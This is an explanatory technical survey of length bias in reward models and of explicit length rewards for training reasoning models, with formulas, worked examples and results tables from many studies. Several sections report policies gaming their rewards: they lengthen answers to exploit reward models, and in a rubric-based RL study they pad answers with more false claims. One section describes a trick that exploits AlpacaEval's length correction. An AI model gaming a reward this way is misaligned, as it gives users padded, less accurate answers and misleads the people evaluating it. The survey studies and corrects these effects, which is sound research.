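To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. They then adjust the model's score $r$ to minimise

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other one. The model treats $\sigma$ of the difference in scores as the probability that the first answer wins.

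A preference label records which answer won but not why, and longer answers win more often than not. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to open questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations in which a language model produced the better and worse replies from different prompts. Always choosing the longer answer matched the label in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. A reward model whose only input was which answer was longer would minimise its loss on RLCD by scoring that answer 0.54 higher, because $\sigma(0.54)$ is about 0.631.

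The trained reward models relied on length far more than these percentages suggest. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the difference between the reward model's scores for the two answers in each pair during training. For most pairs the difference stayed close to zero, so the model learned little from them. In most pairs with a large difference, the model scored the longer answer higher, including pairs where people had preferred the shorter one. The model may therefore learn mostly from a small set of easy pairs.

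Reinforcement learning then exploits the bias. Subtracting the group's mean reward does not remove a bonus that grows with length, so longer responses get higher advantages. Combining such a reward model with a brevity reward sets two rewards against each other, as Ichihara and colleagues did deliberately in their instruction-following experiment.

### How much of the reward gain came from length?

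Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models using PPO, with a separate reward model for each dataset. They grouped the answers from before and after training by length, in bands of 20 tokens, and measured how much the reward rose within each band. The average of these gains, weighted by the number of answers in each band, estimates how much the reward improved for answers of equal length.

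| Measure | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Reward gain at equal length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of gain at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length reward only | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight untrained answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

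On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain in reward came from changes other than longer answers. This estimate is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share from other changes was 15%. On Stack, the original answers were already close to the length limit, so the model had less to gain from writing more.

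The win rates compare each method's responses with those of the model before PPO, as judged by language models that simulate human annotators. One set of runs replaced the learned reward with a score that depended only on how far a response's length was from a target. These runs did about as well as those with the learned reward on all three datasets.

The simulated annotators may favour long answers, but this does not fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the model trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight answers sampled before this training averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the model had to lengthen its answers by adding descriptive content. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, but only from 59% to 58% on Stack.

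The study covers small models and preference data from 2023 or earlier, so its percentages do not describe current systems. It does show that increases in reward and win rate can both come largely from longer answers.

### The same bias in evaluation

AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chat models, also favoured long answers. It uses a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, a version of GPT-4. The baseline scores 50% against itself by definition. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the same model scored 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

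Their correction fits a regression that predicts the judge's choices:

$$P(\text{win})=\sigma\left(a_m+\phi_m\tanh\frac{L_m-L_b}{s}+c_m\gamma_x\right).$$

Here $a_m$ represents the quality of model $m$, $L_m$ and $L_b$ are the lengths of its answer and the baseline's, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences. The coefficient $\phi_m$ measures the effect of length. The last term accounts for the difficulty of instruction $x$. The tanh function flattens out, so each further increase in length matters less.

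The corrected win rate is the average of the predictions over all instructions, with the length difference set to zero. Suppose a model is as good as the baseline but its answers are one standard deviation longer, and $\phi_m$ is 0.5. Its win rate would be 59% before the correction and 50% after it.

With length control, the concise version of the baseline scored 41.9% and the detailed version scored 51.6%. Length control also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. This comparison covers 38 models and has a p-value of 0.07, so the improvement is likely but not certain.

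The correction can also create a new loophole. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and similar in length. The regression then attributed the losses to length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of $\phi_m$ reduced the corrected win rate to 12.2%.

### Subtracting the fitted effect of length

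A similar correction works on reward scores. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that a score is the sum of an answer's quality and a bonus that depends only on its length. They score a large set of answers and fit a smooth curve $\hat r(L)$ to the scores, using mainly answers of similar length to estimate each point. They then subtract the curve:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}(x,y)=r(x,y)-\hat r(L_y).$$

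Suppose a 400-word answer scores 3.0 and a 100-word answer scores 1.8. If typical answers of those lengths score 2.5 and 1.0, subtracting these typical scores gives corrected scores of 0.5 and 0.8, so the short answer now ranks higher.

The team tested 33 reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with known preferences. The average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.293 to 0.023. Accuracy rose by 3.11 points on average when the team also subtracted a small fixed penalty per character before fitting the curve.

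The corrected scores also helped in training. The team used them to pick the best and worst of five answers to each prompt, then trained on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from preferences without a reinforcement learning loop. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was about 9.5 points higher than with uncorrected scores for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and 7 points higher for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

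The curve combines answers to different prompts, whereas GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt. For example, if difficult questions get long answers and low scores, the curve could hide a preference for longer answers to the same prompt.

### Balancing the preference data

Developers can also remove the imbalance before training the reward model. Let $N(d)$ be the number of pairs in which the preferred answer is $d$ tokens longer. Singhal and colleagues grouped the length differences into bins of 10 tokens and discarded pairs at random until both directions had

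$$\min\big(N(d),\,N(-d)\big)$$

pairs in each bin. Always choosing the longer answer is then right only half the time.

| Dataset | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, balanced | Length correlation, original | Length correlation, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | 70.0% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 80.0% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Balancing removed the correlation on two datasets but lowered accuracy on all three, leaving the WebGPT model barely better than chance. The drop in accuracy may come partly from having fewer training pairs and partly from test data in which longer answers are still preferred more often.

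The policies trained with these reward models gave mixed results. On Stack, answers shrank to 148 tokens and won 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. On RLCD, they shrank from 94 to 82 tokens and won only 44%.

Another change to the data was to add pairs in which even the worse answer to a question was ranked above a good answer to a different question. These pairs teach relevance, which length cannot predict. They lowered the length correlations to between 0.35 and 0.43, while accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly on all three datasets.

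### Two reward heads, one discarded

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, train a reward model to separate length from quality. The model has two output layers, or heads, which produce a quality score $r_Q$ and a length score $r_L$. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta r_Q+\Delta r_L),\qquad |\rho(r_Q,L)|-\rho(r_L,L),\qquad |W_QW_L^{\top}|.$$

The symbol $\Delta$ means the preferred answer's score minus the other's, $\rho$ is the correlation within a training batch, and $W_Q$ and $W_L$ are the weights of the two heads. The losses have these effects:

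- The ranking loss makes the two scores together predict people's preferences.
- The correlation loss pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards 0 and the length score's towards 1.
- The last loss makes the heads use different directions in the model's internal representation.

After training, the team discards the length head and uses only $r_Q$ as the reward.

ODIN is a reward model trained on about 22,000 human preferences. Its scores had a correlation of −0.03 with answer length, and its accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. Eight students compared answers from policies trained with ODIN and policies trained with an ordinary reward model plus a length penalty. At each of three matched lengths, they preferred the answers from the policies trained with ODIN.

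The accuracy on different kinds of pairs shows that some bias remained:

| Test pairs | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| preferred answer is longer (66% of pairs) | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| preferred answer is shorter | 39.3% | 45.4% |

These figures imply that the ordinary model scored the longer answer higher in about 78% of pairs and ODIN in about 73%, while people preferred the longer answer in 66%. ODIN's scores can have almost no correlation with length and still favour longer answers because the correlation is measured across answers to many different prompts. The longer answer in a pair may not be long compared with the whole batch.

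### Newer reward models can penalise length

Length bias no longer always favours long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested an older reward model based on DeBERTa and four newer ones, including the leader on RewardBench 2. For each GSM8K maths problem, it used a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer of similar length (171 words) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). An unbiased model should rank the short and wordy correct answers above the wrong one equally often.

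All five models had a statistically significant length bias. The DeBERTa model ranked the correct answer above the wrong one more often when the correct answer was wordy. Several newer models favoured concise answers, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect.

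Their own correction changes the model's internal activations. They average the activations for wordy and concise correct answers, take the difference as a direction $p$ of length 1, and remove that direction from each activation $h$:

$$h_{\text{new}}=h-(p^{\top}h)\,p.$$

This correction narrowed the gap between wordy and concise answers but lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.8 points. On new AlpacaEval prompts, the average size of the correlation between score and length within each prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04, which was better than Huang and colleagues' method achieved. When the corrected models picked the best of 64 answers to new GSM8K problems, accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

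Reward models can also respond to paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type, according to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026). Correcting for length alone may lead the policy to exploit these features instead. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting for one feature can have this effect when the features are correlated.

### Do rubrics reward longer answers?

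Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and science questions, using a language model to mark each answer against a rubric. Every criterion in their data had a positive weight, so the reward was

$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $g_k$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it does not. If a criterion asks for a fact, adding that fact raises the score. Adding an irrelevant or false statement costs nothing unless another criterion covers it.

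In a sample of 500 prompts, criteria that an answer could meet by including something carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that required the judge to verify correctness or check that something was absent carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers became much longer and contained more false claims.

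Adding many criteria can turn a weak link with length into a strong one. Suppose each of $K$ equally weighted criteria has the same variance and a correlation of $c$ with length, and the criteria are related to one another only through length. The correlation between the total and length is then

$$\frac{Kc}{\sqrt{K+K(K-1)c^2}}.$$

The sampled prompts had about 26 criteria each. With $c=0.2$, a single criterion has a correlation of 0.2 with length, but the sum of 26 has a correlation of 0.72. Standardising each criterion separately would not reduce this, because it does not change the correlations.

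A more accurate judge does not solve the problem either. In the medical run with the stronger training judge, three frontier models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the original model's answers on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. Current judges therefore do not always favour the longer answer, and the rubric can affect which answer is chosen more than the judge does.

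Mahmoud and colleagues show only that these changes occurred together. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) gives stronger evidence about the cause because it changes the reward. The original reward measures recall, or how much of the rubric an answer covers. The new one also measures precision, by checking whether each part of the answer is necessary and factually correct. Answers became shorter but covered a similar amount of the rubric. Their win rate against the original model on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, rose from 22.1% to 74.1%.

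Rubrics do not always make answers longer. In a small *Autorubric* (2026) experiment on following complex instructions, average length fell from 1,097 to 733 tokens, while the number of answers with a perfect score rose from 21 to 30 out of 81. This may be because extra text is more likely to break an instruction than to lower a score for medical completeness. But in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), removing the length penalty from the rubric-based reward made length grow without limit.

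### When length is part of quality

A longer answer may be better because it covers more of the question. Removing every correlation between score and length then removes useful information too. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality $q$ plus a bias of $b$ for each unit of length $L$. A straight line fitted to the scores has the slope

$$b+\frac{\text{Cov}(q,L)}{\text{Var}(L)}.$$

The second term is the real relationship between quality and length. If the bias adds 0.2 points per 100 words and real quality adds another 0.3, the correction subtracts all 0.5 and so penalises thorough answers. Huang and colleagues avoid this only by assuming that average quality does not depend on length.

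*Reward Bias Substitution* reports that Bu and colleagues (2025) tested data balancing and two-headed reward models on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. Both methods more than doubled the failure rate on these prompts and lowered overall accuracy.

Researchers try to separate length bias from quality by controlling for length. Singhal and colleagues compared rewards at equal length, and ODIN's human raters compared answers of similar length. These comparisons show whether a model has improved in other ways, but they don't count the value of useful detail that needs more words. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their length-corrected win rate relies on a similar simplification.

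Fein and colleagues instead held correctness fixed and changed the wording. This tests bias more directly, but it needs answers that someone can check, so it is harder to apply to advice or essays. For open questions, Mahmoud and colleagues counted the claims in each answer and how many were false, which helps distinguish added information from padding and errors.

The two approaches can give conflicting results for the same model. On RewardBench 2, the scores of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model had a correlation of 0.27 with length, which looks like a preference for long answers. In the maths test, where correctness was fixed, the same model gave wordier answers lower scores. Fein and colleagues' correction therefore raised the correlation with length slightly, to 0.31, whereas a method designed to bring it to zero would have increased the penalty on wordiness.

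## How do explicit length rewards work, and what do they cost?

Explicit length rewards have shortened the responses of small reasoning models by half or more. Accuracy usually stays about the same on easy problems, but on hard ones it can fall clearly or rise slightly, depending as much on the rest of the training recipe as on the length formula. In the formulas below, $r$ is a correctness reward of 0 or 1 and $L$ is the response's length in tokens.

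### Limits on the number of tokens

The simplest design is a hard limit, also called truncation:

$$R=\begin{cases} r & \text{if } L\le L_{\max}\\ 0 & \text{if } L>L_{\max}.\end{cases}$$

A response earns the reward only if it is correct and within a length limit. The software can stop generating at the limit, which saves compute during training. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, correct answers of 500 and 3,999 tokens earn the same reward, while a response that needs 4,001 tokens earns nothing.

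*DAPO* uses a gradual penalty near the limit, which it adds to the correctness reward:

$$P(L)=\begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } L\le L_{\max}-L_{\text{buffer}}\\[2pt] \dfrac{L_{\max}-L_{\text{buffer}}-L}{L_{\text{buffer}}} & \text{if } L_{\max}-L_{\text{buffer}}<L\le L_{\max}\\[6pt] -1 & \text{if } L>L_{\max}.\end{cases}$$

The DAPO team set the limit at 20,480 tokens and the buffer at 4,096. The penalty therefore starts at 16,384 tokens, and a response of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a correct answer scores higher than any wrong one even after the largest penalty.

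They softened the limit because sound reasoning may be cut off before it finishes, and punishing it makes the reward noisy. Excluding truncated responses from the loss raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%, and adding the gradual penalty later raised it from 38% to 41%. They added their techniques one after another, so these gains may depend on the order. A penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens mainly stops very long responses and does little to make ordinary ones concise.

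### Scores relative to the other responses

A fixed limit treats every problem alike. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), the Kimi Team's report on its multimodal reasoning model, instead compares each response with the shortest and longest in its group:

$$\ell_i=0.5-\frac{L_i-L_{\text{shortest}}}{L_{\text{longest}}-L_{\text{shortest}}}.$$

A correct answer receives $\ell_i$, while a wrong one receives $\ell_i$ or 0, whichever is lower. The team multiplies this score by a weight and adds it to the correctness reward. If all the responses have the same length, every score is 0.

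Suppose the long answers in the group of four responses to a maths problem have 1,000 tokens and the short ones have 100. The table below shows the totals with a weight of 1. The last column gives each total minus the group's mean, which is the only adjustment the Kimi algorithm makes to the rewards.

| Response | Length score | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, long) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
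| B (correct, short) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| C (wrong, short) | 0 | 0 | −0.375 |
| D (wrong, long) | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.875 |

This is the order the designer wanted, because being short doesn't make a wrong answer any better. But as with standardisation, the result does not depend on the absolute size of the differences in length.

The Kimi Team found that the penalty could slow learning at the start, so they trained without it first and then applied it at a constant strength. Yuan, Xie and colleagues, in *Shorten After You're Right*, also restrict their penalty to correct responses, arguing that penalising length indiscriminately can suppress exploration and destabilise training.

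Several other methods adapt the penalty to the group or the problem. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DRPO*, collect their formulas:

| Method | Reward | Basis of the length term |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO-LP | $r\left(1-\alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{L-\text{mean}}{\text{std}}\right)\right)$ | lengths of the correct answers to the same prompt |
| ALP | $r-\beta L\max(p,\,1/G)$ | the share $p$ of the group that is correct |
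| ShorterBetter | $\alpha r-\beta\,\lvert L-L^*\rvert$ | the shortest correct answer in the group, $L^*$ |
| LASER-D | $r+\alpha r$ if $L\le L_A$, otherwise $r$ | a target $L_A$ that changes with difficulty |

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are coefficients. If no answer in the group is correct, ShorterBetter uses the group's average length for $L^*$. HAPO compares each response with the shortest correct answer the model has produced for that question at any point in training.

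Designers can also treat length as a constraint. Li, Ma and colleagues do this in *LEASH* with a Lagrange multiplier that adapts during training, because they consider fixed penalties hard to tune.

### A target in the prompt, or a selection of short answers

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put the desired length in the prompt and train the model to respect it. The same model can then reason briefly or at length on request. In the variant called L1-Max, which treats the target $L_T$ as a maximum, the reward is

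$$R=r\cdot\text{clip}\big(\alpha(L_T-L)+\delta,\ 0,\ 1\big).$$

With a target of 4,000 tokens, $\alpha=0.0003$ and $\delta=0.5$, a correct answer receives the full reward up to about 2,333 tokens, half the reward at 4,000 and none beyond about 5,667. Aggarwal and Welleck report that accuracy changes smoothly with the requested length, and that their 1.5-billion-parameter model outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o at equal reasoning lengths.

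Group Filtered Policy Optimization (GFPO), which Shrivastava and colleagues introduced in 2025, leaves the reward alone and changes which responses the model learns from. It samples a large group, keeps a subset $S$ of $k$ responses and ignores the rest:

$$\hat A_i=\begin{cases}\dfrac{R_i-\text{mean}_S(R)}{\text{std}_S(R)} & \text{if } i\in S\\[6pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The subset contains either the shortest responses or those with the most reward per token. If it kept the two shortest of the four maths responses, the correct one would have an advantage of 1 and the wrong one −1. Neither long response would be penalised, even though one of them is wrong.

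That gap may matter. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) tried to reproduce GFPO by keeping the eight shortest of 16 responses. Responses from both of their small models grew longer than without any length control. They suspect that the method discards the long wrong answers that training needs to discourage. They tested only the simplest version of GFPO.

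Selecting by reward per token has a different weakness when the reward is 0 or 1. Every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, so if a group contains at least $k$ correct answers, all $k$ selected answers have a reward of 1 and their advantages are zero.

### When a correct long answer gets a negative advantage

A length reward can push a correct answer's total reward below its group's mean, so that training makes the answer less likely, as with response A under sum-then-normalise.

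Li, Chen and colleagues illustrate this with six responses, three of them correct. The correct ones have 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens and earn 0.73, 0.60 and 0.20 after a length penalty, while the wrong ones earn 0. The mean reward of all six is 0.255, so the advantage of the longest correct answer drops from 1 to about −0.18, even though it still earns more than any wrong answer.

How often this happens depends on the problem's difficulty. Suppose a share $p$ of the group is correct and the correct answers lose $\bar c$ on average for their length. A correct answer that loses $c$ has a negative advantage when

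$$1-c<p\,(1-\bar c),\qquad\text{or}\qquad c>1-p+p\,\bar c.$$

If half the group is correct and the average penalty is 0.1, a correct answer has to lose more than 0.55 to the penalty before training discourages it. If the whole group is correct, it has to lose only more than 0.1. A mild penalty therefore discourages correct answers mainly on problems that the model nearly always solves, where a designer may well want the model to drop the longer ones.

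The example in *DRPO* uses a strong penalty. Its rewards match the RLOO-LP formula with $\alpha=1$, but the team's experiments used values only up to 0.4. At 0.4, the 4,000-token answer would still have an advantage of 0.69.

A worse failure occurs when a correct answer scores below a wrong one. In another of the paper's examples, ShorterBetter uses $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=0.001$, and the shortest correct answer has 1,200 tokens. A correct answer of 3,600 tokens scores −0.4, while a wrong one of 1,200 tokens scores 0. Rewarding brevity only in correct answers prevents this, but some correct answers can still score below the mean.

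### DRPO: comparing correct answers only with each other

DRPO (Decoupled Reward Policy Optimization) removes wrong answers from the comparison of lengths. Let $s_i$ be the average log-probability of the tokens in response $i$. For each prompt, training maximises

$$\frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i\in\text{correct}}\omega_i s_i\;-\;\tau\log\left(\frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j\in\text{wrong}}e^{s_j/\tau}\right),\qquad \omega_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i/\lambda}}{\text{mean}_{\text{correct}}\big(e^{\ell/\lambda}\big)}.$$

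Here $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers, and $\ell_i=1-L_i/C$ is a length reward, where $L_i$ is the length of answer $i$ and $C$ is the maximum length. The first part raises the probability of correct answers, with larger weights $\omega_i$ for shorter ones. The second part lowers the probability of wrong answers, especially those to which the model assigns high probability, and $\tau$ controls how strongly this part concentrates on them. A separate penalty limits how far each update moves the policy.

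The parameter $\lambda$ sets the length pressure. For the three correct answers above and a maximum of 8,000 tokens, the weights are:

| Length | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 1.21 | 1.85 |
| 2,500 tokens | 1.06 | 0.99 |
| 4,000 tokens | 0.73 | 0.15 |

The weights are always positive and average 1, so the length reward shifts reinforcement among correct answers without reducing the total. But a positive weight does not guarantee that an answer becomes more likely. In a group with no wrong answers, raising the probability of the short answers leaves less probability for the long ones.

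Li, Chen and colleagues trained three DeepSeek-R1 models on about 40,000 maths problems, with eight responses per prompt. They tested each model on GSM8K, MATH-500, OlympiadBench and AIME. The table gives the average accuracy and length for the setting of each method with the best balance between the two:

| Method | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens | 8B accuracy | 8B tokens |
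|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAPO | 53.4% | 1,791 | 59.6% | 1,717 | 59.5% | 1,981 |
| RLOO-LP | 56.7% | 2,531 | 69.2% | 2,649 | 61.9% | 2,249 |
| ALP | 60.6% | 3,494 | 67.9% | 2,170 | 63.7% | 2,358 |
| DRPO | 62.4% | 1,527 | 71.4% | 1,502 | 69.0% | 1,758 |

Models trained with DRPO were the most accurate at every size and produced the shortest responses. The score used to measure the trade-off between accuracy and length subtracts ten times the relative loss of accuracy from the relative reduction in tokens. A model that halves its responses and loses 5% of its accuracy scores zero.

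Part of DRPO's lead comes from building on DisCO, an earlier method from the same group, while RLOO-LP builds on a simpler algorithm. The published scores imply that, before any length penalty, the 7B model reached about 73% accuracy with DisCO and 70% with the simpler algorithm. Comparing DRPO with DisCO therefore shows its own effect more clearly. DRPO cut the average response from 3,053 to 1,502 tokens and lost 2.6% of its accuracy, while RLOO-LP cut its responses from 2,975 to 1,841 tokens and lost 7.1%.

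All these tests stopped responses at about 8,000 tokens. Without length-reward training, a DeepSeek-R1 7B model uses about 13,000 tokens per AIME problem when the limit is high enough. The cut-off therefore lowers the accuracy of long reasoning and makes the accuracy lost by shortening responses look smaller than it is.

The ALP results may also reflect normalisation. ALP's coefficient $\beta$ was at most 0.0000001, so 1,000 extra tokens lowered the reward by no more than 0.0001. Yet judging by the scores, the 7B model lost at least 15% of its accuracy at that setting. When every answer in a group is correct, standardising the rewards cancels the size of a small penalty, which would explain how such a small one could reduce accuracy so much.

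### DLER: a plain limit with a different training recipe

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, kept the hard limit and changed the rest of the training. The team, at NVIDIA, set the limit at 4,000 tokens and trained the 1.5B and 7B DeepSeek-R1 models with 16 responses per prompt. They made three changes to GRPO:

- They subtract the group's mean reward but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. With GRPO, the 7B model's accuracy on AIME kept falling as responses shortened. With this change it began to recover after about 100 steps, ending around 3 points higher at a similar length.
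- They raise the upper limit of the clip. The tokens that the old limit excluded made up only about 1% of the total, but many were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning.
- They discard prompts whose responses all earn 0 or all earn 1, and sample others until the batch is full. At the start, nearly half the prompts had only zero rewards, mostly because every response was too long. Later, about 40% had only perfect rewards.

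Without this filter, the average response settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit. With it, responses first became shorter and then grew again to use the available budget. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute the short responses without the filter to easy prompts, which let the model overfit to short answers. But a group with identical rewards has zero advantage, so it cannot directly push the model towards shorter answers. The filter more likely helps by filling the batch with problems whose responses earn different rewards, so the model can still learn from them.

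The team tested the models on five sets of maths problems with up to 32,000 tokens per response. The table includes Laser-DE, a rival method with a length target that depends on difficulty, and a second version of DLER with a tighter limit for easy problems:

| Model | Training | AIME accuracy | AIME tokens | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | none | 29.8% | 16,916 | 51.7% | 10,499 |
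| | Laser-DE | 30.6% | 8,194 | 54.6% | 4,882 |
| | DLER | 34.4% | 3,551 | 56.7% | 2,466 |
| | DLER, tighter on easy problems | 34.4% | 2,888 | 57.4% | 2,106 |
| 7B | none | 55.4% | 13,241 | 68.0% | 7,747 |
| | Laser-DE | 55.2% | 5,691 | 67.9% | 3,209 |
| | DLER | 55.6% | 3,230 | 69.7% | 2,405 |
| | DLER, tighter on easy problems | 53.9% | 2,878 | 69.5% | 2,167 |

DLER shortened responses by 77% and 69% and was slightly more accurate than the original model. Some of the accuracy gain may come from the extra maths training, which could have helped even without a length limit.

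The most informative experiment used the same recipe with four length rewards: the hard limit, a cosine-shaped penalty, L1-Max and Laser. Each produced a different balance between accuracy and length, and none was best on both. Laser did better with the new recipe than in its original form. The choice of length reward therefore seems to matter less than the optimisation used with it, at least for these models.

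The recipe did, however, reduce accuracy on a stronger 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model. With a limit of 6,000 tokens, the average response fell from 5,996 to 2,735 tokens and AIME accuracy fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. Liu, Dong and colleagues blame the public training data, which may be too easy for that model. They recovered the lost accuracy by keeping only the largest quarter of the weight changes, scaling them by 0.7 and adding them to the original model. The merged model scored 66.7% and averaged 3,237 tokens.

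### How long should reasoning be?

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota compared length-control methods in a matched setup and varied the strength of each one. This produced many trained models with different average lengths:

| Model | Task | Methods compared |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | maths | mean loss per response, mean loss over all tokens, RLOO-LP, ALP, DRPO |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | code | mean loss over all tokens, ALP |
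| Qwen3 1.7B | maths | mean loss over all tokens, ALP |
| Qwen3 4B Base | maths | mean loss over all tokens, ALP |

The two baselines average the loss in different ways and have no length penalty. Each run used 16 responses per prompt, each up to about 16,000 tokens long. The tests covered AIME 2024 and 2025, AMC, MATH-500 and two sets of programming problems.

On most benchmarks, accuracy rose with response length up to an intermediate point, then levelled off or fell. The clearest case was Qwen3 4B on AIME 2024, where the best ALP version reached 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the version without a penalty reached 19.5% with over 12,000. The pattern was weaker on the smaller Qwen3 model, where training without a penalty did as well as the best penalised version or slightly better.

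To find out what goes wrong, the team identified the most common answer to each problem. They then measured how often that answer was right (mode accuracy) and what share of responses gave a different answer (mode leakage).

Responses that are too short fail because the model has not converged on an answer, and its most common answer is often wrong. Responses that are too long fail because individual attempts differ more often from the most common answer, even though that answer is correct more often than it is with short responses.

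A hypothetical example with two problems shows how both can be true. A model with brief reasoning solves the first problem in 90% of attempts. On the second, it gives the right answer in 30% of attempts and the same wrong answer in 60%. A model with long reasoning solves the first problem in 60% of attempts and the second in 45%, and its errors are scattered over many different answers. The long model has lower average accuracy than the brief one (52.5% against 60%) but higher mode accuracy (100% against 50%). A user who takes one response should prefer the brief model, while one who samples many and takes a majority vote should prefer the long one.

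The decline at long lengths persisted when the team doubled the test limit from about 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, so it was not due to responses running out of room. The weak results at short lengths also remained when every method had the same number of GPU-hours, so lack of training time did not explain them. But the experiment changes length through the penalties, which may affect accuracy in other ways, and no model has more than 4 billion parameters.

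The study also found that training was unstable with both DRPO and ordinary GRPO on a Qwen3 1.7B base model, whose response lengths vary widely, and that wrong answers became longer than correct ones. Both methods divide each response's contribution to the loss by its length, so separating the length reward for correct answers does not remove the loss's length bias.

### Easy problems and hard ones

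An average across benchmarks can hide differences in how much accuracy a model loses when its responses get shorter. On grade-school problems from GSM8K, DRPO cut the 1.5B model's responses from 1,563 to 356 tokens, and the model lost 1.1% of its accuracy. For the same model on AIME, the published balance score implies a relative loss of 7% to 17%. The 7B model lost 0.6% on GSM8K while its responses shrank from 969 to 261 tokens.

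On AIME 2025, the hardest benchmark in Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota's study, the accuracy of the two Qwen3 models kept rising with response length across the whole range, from 27.4% to 35.6% for the 1.7B model and from 13.3% to 21.5% for the 4B model. The best length may be longer than any they trained the models to produce.

Methods that adapt to difficulty shorten responses mainly on easier problems, where this is least likely to reduce accuracy. ALP multiplies its length penalty by the model's success rate on each problem, so with 16 responses per prompt, the penalty for an extra token is up to 16 times as large on a problem the model always solves as on one it almost never solves. The second version of DLER lowers the limit from 4,000 to 2,000 tokens for problems the model solves at least half the time. This saved a further 15% of tokens for the 1.5B model and 10% for the 7B model. But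 the 7B model lost 1.7 points on AIME, so tightening the limit on easy problems may still affect hard ones.

### Shorter responses or better use of tokens?

A model that stops earlier reasons more efficiently than another only if it is more accurate at the same length, or equally accurate with fewer tokens. A simple ratio of accuracy to tokens does not distinguish more efficient reasoning from merely stopping earlier. For example, a model that guesses at once and scores 30% with 100 tokens has more than three times the ratio of one that scores 90% with 1,000.

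Liu, Dong and colleagues tested this by cutting off every model's responses at 4,000 or 5,000 tokens. Under both limits, DLER was more accurate on AIME and OlympiadBench than the original models and two other models adapted to give shorter responses. Some of its advantage over the original models is expected, because DLER had been trained to finish within 4,000 tokens and they had not.

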